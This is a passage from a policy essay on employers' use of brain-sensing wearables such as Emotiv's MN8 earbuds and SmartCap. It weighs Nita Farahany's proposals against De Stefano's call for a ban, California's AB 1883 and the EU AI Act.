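Farahany says employers could use those results to decide whom to promote, keep or fire. She names no employer that has done this with attention data. Emotiv told Vice that all its clients sign an agreement not to promote, demote, sanction or dismiss anyone on the basis of brain data, but it refused to show the wording. Welcome to the Jungle reports that Chile's Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv in August 2023 for using customers' brain data in research without their consent. The ruling weakens Le's assurance that "the data belongs to you", though the case did not involve employers.

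Even an employer acting in good faith could make poor decisions with these scores. Judging by the students in Hassib's study, a ranking by engagement could put someone engrossed in the news above a colleague doing dull but necessary work.

Farahany's fear about cognitive decline would take more steps to come true. She told Marcus that headsets and brain-training games offered through wellness programmes could track a worker's decline over time, and that these programmes lack some of the protections that cover other health data. The first step, offering headsets through wellness programmes, is realistic. Le expected employers to offer the MN8 this way, perhaps with discounts on medical insurance, and Emotiv now markets it for that use.

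It is much less certain that monitoring attention can reveal illness. Emotiv says it does not design its products for diagnosis, and Farahany gave Marcus no evidence that earbuds could detect early dementia. A worker's attention score might equally fall because of a new baby or a tedious project.

Someone could still lose their job because of a mistaken guess, though American law addresses this to some extent. Joyce Smithey, an employment lawyer, told Vice that the Americans with Disabilities Act also protects people who only appear to have a disability. In her view, a manager who gave someone less responsibility because their brainwaves seemed to suggest a disorder would violate the act. Farahany's statement to Marcus that there is "no check" on how employers use such data therefore goes too far, at least for the United States.

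### What monitoring might do to workers

Farahany fears that workers will censor their own thoughts. No current wearable can detect that someone is thinking about joining a union, but such workers would have some reason to worry. If an employee's earbuds recorded a jump in stress while the employee was reading a message from a union organiser, an employer with access to both the stress score and the computer log could match the times and infer, rightly or wrongly, that the employee was interested in joining.

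AttentivU offers a little indirect support. Seven participants said that knowing about the monitoring made them pay closer attention, and one kept telling herself to concentrate even when the scarf was still. People seem to redirect their attention when they think a device is monitoring them. But these participants were trying to follow a lecture, and the researchers had no power over their jobs. Farahany cites no study of workers avoiding thoughts about unions. Such a study would be hard to run because researchers would have to ask workers about thoughts they had tried not to have.

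Farahany argues that tracking attention can lower output by stressing workers and stifling useful daydreaming. She relies partly on research on 900 teams at Boston Consulting Group, which found that downtime improved alertness, creativity and the quality of work. She also draws on decades of studies linking high demands and low control at work to depression and heart disease. These findings make it reasonably likely that constant monitoring does harm, but the studies did not test brain sensors, and downtime is not quite the same as daydreaming during a task.

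The AttentivU quiz scores are evidence for the opposite, at least over a single lecture. But Kosmyna and Maes do not want people to wear the device all day, because continuous high engagement can harm learning, and they don't know whether repeated prompts exhaust a person's "reserve of attention". The MN8's prompts to take a break might even increase downtime, if managers let people take the breaks.

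If Farahany is right that monitoring lowers output, employers have a selfish reason to stop, and she suspects that many will. After a public outcry, Zoom dropped a feature that alerted hosts when someone had minimised the meeting window for more than 30 seconds. The argument about output may be the one most likely to persuade an executive, but it is a weak basis for a law, because workers would need legal protection most if intrusive monitoring turned out to be profitable.

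### Workers' fears and the case for self-monitoring

In Farahany's survey of 110 Americans, employers' use of brain data was by far the leading fear, which suggests that many people share her concern. The sample is small, but it can support that broad finding if the lead was as wide as she says. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points for a result of 50%. The survey therefore can't reliably rank the lesser fears or compare groups such as miners and office workers. It also doesn't show how many employers monitor brains or misuse the results, because it measured only what people feared.

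Farahany proposes instead that workers monitor themselves and keep control of the data. She compares this to the tomato-shaped timer she uses to divide her work into short sessions. People could learn when and why their attention drifts, and she thinks becoming more productive would help them negotiate pay. That may be true for the first few people to do it, but if a whole department becomes more productive, its managers may just raise their expectations.

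The students in Hassib's study liked having this kind of private dashboard. One was surprised to learn that she had spent 27% of her time on meta tasks, although that figure came from the task log, not her brainwaves.

Emotiv's public position is now close to Farahany's. Old told CalMatters that companies should collect brain data only with consent, that people deserve control over how others use it, and that Emotiv opposes "covert or coercive workplace surveillance". How far this position would protect workers depends on what counts as coercive. An insurance discount for wearing the earbuds is neither secret nor compulsory, but a worker on a tight budget may find it hard to turn down.

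Farahany said in 2026 that keystrokes, social media and heart rate reveal more about workers than neural data does. Employers already collect much of this information. In Duke Magazine she cites a survey of 2,000 employers in which 78% admitted using software to monitor remote or hybrid staff, including their emails, calls and web browsing. Employers could already do most of the harm she describes with those records. For example, a manager can identify a union organiser from archived emails or dismiss someone over a productivity score.

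## What employers should be allowed to know

Farahany wants the law to settle how much employers may learn from their workers' brains, rather than leaving it to employers' goodwill. In a 2023 interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she described a rule that starts from a default of mental privacy, under which employers have no access. This default would come from an international human right to cognitive liberty, which countries would then write into their own laws. An employer who wanted brain data would have to point to a legal exception, and the worker would not have to find a law forbidding its collection.

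An employer needs a legitimate, or "bona fide", reason to qualify for an exception. Farahany's standard example is fatigue in commercial drivers and pilots, whose mental privacy does not outweigh the risk to other people's lives. Even then, the employer should get only the information that reason requires. Brainwaves contain much more than a fatigue level, so an algorithm should extract that level without giving the employer access to the worker's feelings, general thoughts or romantic interest in a colleague. SmartCap roughly follows this design.

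Farahany also wants employers to tell workers about the monitoring, with a company handbook that states exactly what data the employer tracks, how it uses them, where it stores them and whether it overwrites them over time. She favours giving workers the data to manage their own focus and stress, on terms that bar the employer from using them to punish or evaluate workers. But she presented these last points as best practice, which a company can drop when it becomes inconvenient.

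The weakest part of Farahany's proposal is its requirement of a legitimate reason. In her book, she complains that the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires only that employers have "legitimate reasons" for collecting data, and that these include efficiency and productivity. Her own test uses almost the same words, so it would protect workers better than the GDPR only if legislators listed the acceptable reasons and excluded productivity.

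Her conditions in the McKinsey interview also don't include proof that the device works. A mine may have a good reason to monitor fatigue but use a headband that detects it poorly. Regulators may not catch the problem either. Muhl and Andorno (2023), in *Neurosurveillance in the workplace*, point out that manufacturers can avoid the EU's medical device rules by describing a product as intended for "lifestyle and wellbeing". An EEG headset can then reach a workplace without the assessment that a medical device needs.

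Farahany told McKinsey that companies could use brain data to identify neuroatypical people and discriminate against them in hiring. Under her rule, an employer would need a bona fide reason to test an applicant's brain, and a general preference for people who concentrate well should not be enough.

### Why consent is not enough

Farahany objects to letting employers collect whatever workers agree to share, because workers have usually agreed already by taking the job. In most countries, including Mexico and South Korea, she writes, an employee's consent to surveillance satisfies workplace privacy requirements. Once the employer has disclosed brain monitoring in handbooks and privacy notices, "an agreement to work is tantamount to consent".

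Constitutional rights don't necessarily protect workers from brain monitoring. Article 19 of Chile's constitution protects physical and mental integrity, but Farahany notes that an employee can waive that protection. Article 329 of Ecuador's constitution forbids discriminatory instruments that affect people's privacy, which leaves employers free to use the same technology for other purposes.

This argument weakens part of her proposal, because the handbook disclosure she recommends is what lets employers treat accepting a job as consent to monitoring. Disclosure is still useful, since workers can't challenge monitoring they don't know about. But it protects them only if the law also limits what employers may do after disclosing the monitoring.

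Making the device optional may not solve the problem either. Muhl and Andorno imagine the owner of a luxury goods company who orders 120 employees to wear EEG helmets. The staff split evenly in a union vote, so he makes the helmets voluntary and offers wearers 15% more pay. Two months later the wearers are concentrating better and producing more. He rewards them with first choice of shifts and holidays, and with better prospects of promotion and of keeping their jobs. Nobody has to wear a helmet, but employees who refuse miss out on all these benefits. The scheme would fail Farahany's test even with the wearers' consent, because the owner sees their data and uses it to evaluate people.

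Collective agreement is a more promising form of consent, because a union can refuse without any one worker risking their job. The Queensland coal miners had something like this. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, says the GDPR lets European countries set stricter rules for employees' data through legislation or collective agreements. Farahany leaves this out when she describes the GDPR as a low minimum standard. But the owner in Muhl and Andorno's story got around a deadlocked union by paying workers individually, so a collective right would have to prevent such deals.

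### A false choice, or a fairer dystopia?

In her 2023 talk at Davos, Farahany said that neurotechnology had "extraordinary promise" if done well and could become deeply oppressive if done poorly, and that there was still time to choose. Futurism called this a false dichotomy because both options involve employers using brain sensors, and argued for rejecting the sensors instead. It also asked why workers who have no say over surveillance now should expect to get one, and noted that she was speaking to the executives and politicians who would make the choice for them.

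The first complaint is unfair to Farahany's full proposal, which gives employers no access by default. A worker could refuse everything except, in a few dangerous jobs, a fatigue check. The complaint about power is harder to answer. Farahany could reply that workers need a legal right because they lack bargaining power, but until countries adopt one, whether employers follow her best practices depends on people like those in that audience.

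De Stefano makes a more radical case on the labour law blog OnLabor. He was not replying to Farahany, but his argument applies to her. He argues that stopping employers from using brain data in discriminatory ways is not enough, because managers should not be able to read workers' minds in the first place. Workers, he writes, "should not just be offered a fairer dystopia". He would ban the collection and use of brain data at work, along with any processing aimed at tracking emotions or mental states, except in "truly indispensable cases".

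De Stefano's model is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers in the United States from giving lie detector tests. Workers generally can't consent to give up their rights under the act, so an employer gains nothing by putting a polygraph clause in the contract.

De Stefano and Farahany would both generally bar employers' access, with some exceptions, but De Stefano would make the exceptions much harder to get. SmartCap would pass Farahany's test, because preventing fatigue is a legitimate interest. It would probably fail De Stefano's until someone showed that it prevents crashes that an eyelid camera or a pre-shift reaction test would not. His ban would also rule out things Farahany welcomes, such as employers issuing earbuds that help staff manage stress.

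Farahany would probably reply that a near-total ban would deprive workers of useful tools. That loss seems fairly small, because anyone who wants an EEG headset could still buy one and keep the results. Workers would mainly lose employer discounts and the short group studies that Farahany thinks could make offices less stressful. De Stefano's stricter test is therefore better for attention tracking. The choice is less clear for fatigue tracking, because a mistaken ban could lead to deaths.

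Muhl and Andorno make the case for conditional use. They think devices that alert long-distance truck drivers, pilots and emergency medical staff when their attention drops might improve safety. They also cite a survey in which people saw benefits in monitoring themselves but disliked the idea of the technology at work because they worried about privacy and misinterpreted data. This finding supports Farahany's distinction between tools for workers and tools for managers. Muhl and Andorno want governments to set boundaries early, before people get used to trading brain data for convenience.

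### California's ban

California has now set some limits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). A year earlier, legislators had removed brain data from another workplace bill to win enough votes, and Newsom vetoed the amended bill, according to LAist.

California's enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), prohibits public and private employers from using certain AI surveillance tools on employees. The ban covers tools used to recognise or predict a person's emotional state and tools used to collect neural data. It has no exception for workers who consent, which fits Farahany's argument.

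The ban applies only if the tool uses AI, which the act defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. SmartCap's neural networks and the machine learning in Emotiv's MN8 earbuds almost certainly qualify. A device that only recorded and stored EEG probably would not, although Farahany fears stored recordings most. If an employer later used AI to analyse the recordings, the whole system could fall within the ban.

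The act protects employees, not job applicants, so it does not address Farahany's worry about hiring. Amendments in August also removed independent contractors from its protection, which probably excludes many self-employed truckers.

Employers face a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. Barnes & Thornburg warn that this could add up quickly, depending on how officials count violations. A mine that broke the law with 100 drivers would owe up to $50,000 if each driver counted as one violation, but up to $10 million if each driver's 200 shifts counted separately. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also ask a court for an injunction and punitive damages.

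Enforcement depends heavily on those officials. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that the August amendments deleted workers' right to sue for damages and made enforcement optional for the commissioner. Workers may still be able to sue, because the final text mentions an employee recovering the $500 penalty, and a separate state law lets employees sue for civil penalties over Labor Code violations.

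The act also exempts the development of aircraft and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes, but only where a federal law or contract makes the surveillance tool reasonably necessary. A mine or haulage company could not normally use this exemption.

### Whether SmartCap is legal in California

Mines and haulage companies would have to rely instead on section 1581(b), which says the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Lawyers could read this wording in two ways.

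On the broad reading, safety is a separate exception, so a mine could use SmartCap to prevent crashes. LAist described the bill this way, as a ban on employers collecting brain data unless they use it for safety. The trade publication HR Dive also reported that the bill would permit such tools to ensure safety.

On the narrow reading, the condition at the end also applies to safety tools. A security camera without emotion recognition would be legal, but SmartCap would not, because it uses AI and collects neural data. Barnes & Thornburg's summary fits this reading, since it describes tools as lawful for safety or other purposes if they fall outside the ban.

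The drafting history offers some support to each side. An earlier version allowed safety tools only if they contained no AI that made inferences from neural data. That condition would have ruled out SmartCap, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis, *AB 1883* (2026), named as an example of neural data collection. In July the Senate replaced the condition with the present wording, which suggests that legislators wanted to allow some brain sensors. The official summary of the July draft described tools used to ensure safety as exempt.

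However, the August summary dropped the reference to safety, although the clause itself did not change. The new wording may also be shorthand for the old condition. That condition listed gait analysis and several other practices that the same July amendments had removed from the ban, so it was out of date.

The broad reading seems somewhat stronger, because courts usually try to give every provision some effect. Under the narrow reading the clause has none, since a tool outside the ban needs no exception. But a court could also conclude that legislators included the clause only to reassure employers who use ordinary cameras and badges. A company that keeps using SmartCap in California after 1 January will take a legal risk.

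Neither reading of the clause matches Farahany's proposal. The narrow one would forbid fatigue monitoring that she would allow, while the broad one would allow it without most of her conditions, because the clause does not define safety, limit the employer to a fatigue score or expressly forbid using that score to dismiss someone. The broad reading would also still let employers own the data, although Farahany prefers that workers control them. The Assembly committee quotes SmartCap's maker telling buyers that the data are "owned by the customer", which means the employer.

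### Earbuds, webcams and cognitive biometrics

The act is clearer about attention-sensing earbuds such as Emotiv's MN8. An employer who used them to measure office workers' productivity would break the law on either reading, because measuring productivity is not a safety purpose. The case of a crane operator would be harder, because a lapse of attention can kill. Muhl and Andorno note that Emotiv advertises its earbuds for "workplace wellness, safety, and productivity". On the broad reading, an employer could therefore buy them for safety and be tempted to use the scores for productivity.

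Another August amendment narrowed the ban. Earlier drafts banned AI tools "capable of" collecting neural data, while the final text bans using them "for" that purpose. A company can therefore probably give staff MN8 earbuds, which also play music, for phone calls if it leaves the brain sensing switched off.

The table compares Farahany's limits with the likely effect of the act on several kinds of monitoring.

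| What the employer does | Farahany's limits | AB 1883, broad reading | AB 1883, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives drivers' fatigue levels from SmartCap | Allowed, for safety only | Allowed | Illegal |
| Receives office workers' attention scores from earbuds | Not allowed | Illegal | Illegal |
| Supplies earbuds whose scores only the worker sees | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Scores office workers' attention from eye movements on a webcam | Same limits as brain data | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
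| Infers call centre workers' moods from their voices | Same limits as brain data | Illegal | Illegal |

The third row is unclear because a court would have to decide whether an employer who never sees the results is "using" the earbuds on anyone. If the employer is, the act forbids the kind of worker-controlled monitoring that Farahany recommends.

The webcam and the earbuds could produce the same attention score, but the act treats them differently. It defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system and excludes anything inferred from "nonneural information", so an estimate of attention based on eye movements doesn't count. Farahany, Magee and Ienca proposed closing this kind of gap by protecting all "cognitive biometrics", whatever the sensor.

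The Assembly committee reports that some workplaces already use webcams to judge from eye movements, body shifts and facial expressions whether employees are attentive. A company that gave up its earbuds could switch to one of these systems and learn much the same thing. But it could not legally infer emotions, because the act bans that whatever the source of the data. The committee's analysis gives the example of software that monitored the tone of call centre workers at the insurers MetLife and Humana. California has therefore come close to what the three researchers wanted for emotions, but for attention and fatigue it mainly regulates the type of sensor used.

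Extending the law to all cognitive biometrics would risk making it too broad. Local governments already complained that early drafts could cover security cameras, key fobs and workplace chat, and a rule about any data that might reveal a mental state could cover even more. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by adding attention to the list of banned inferences, as they did with emotion, instead of defining every kind of data that might reveal it. They would then need a clear safety exception for fatigue cameras as well as for SmartCap.

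The EU's AI Act has a clearer exception. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18 classes fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and gives the example of systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. SmartCap therefore falls outside the European ban. A score for attention alone probably does too, because attention is not obviously an emotion, so California's law is stricter on this point.

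UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, which Farahany helped draft as one of a group of experts, comes closer to her view of work. LAist describes it as the first global standard for neural data. It warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for transparency and explicit consent. But it does not bind governments, and explicit consent does little to protect a worker who would lose their job for refusing.
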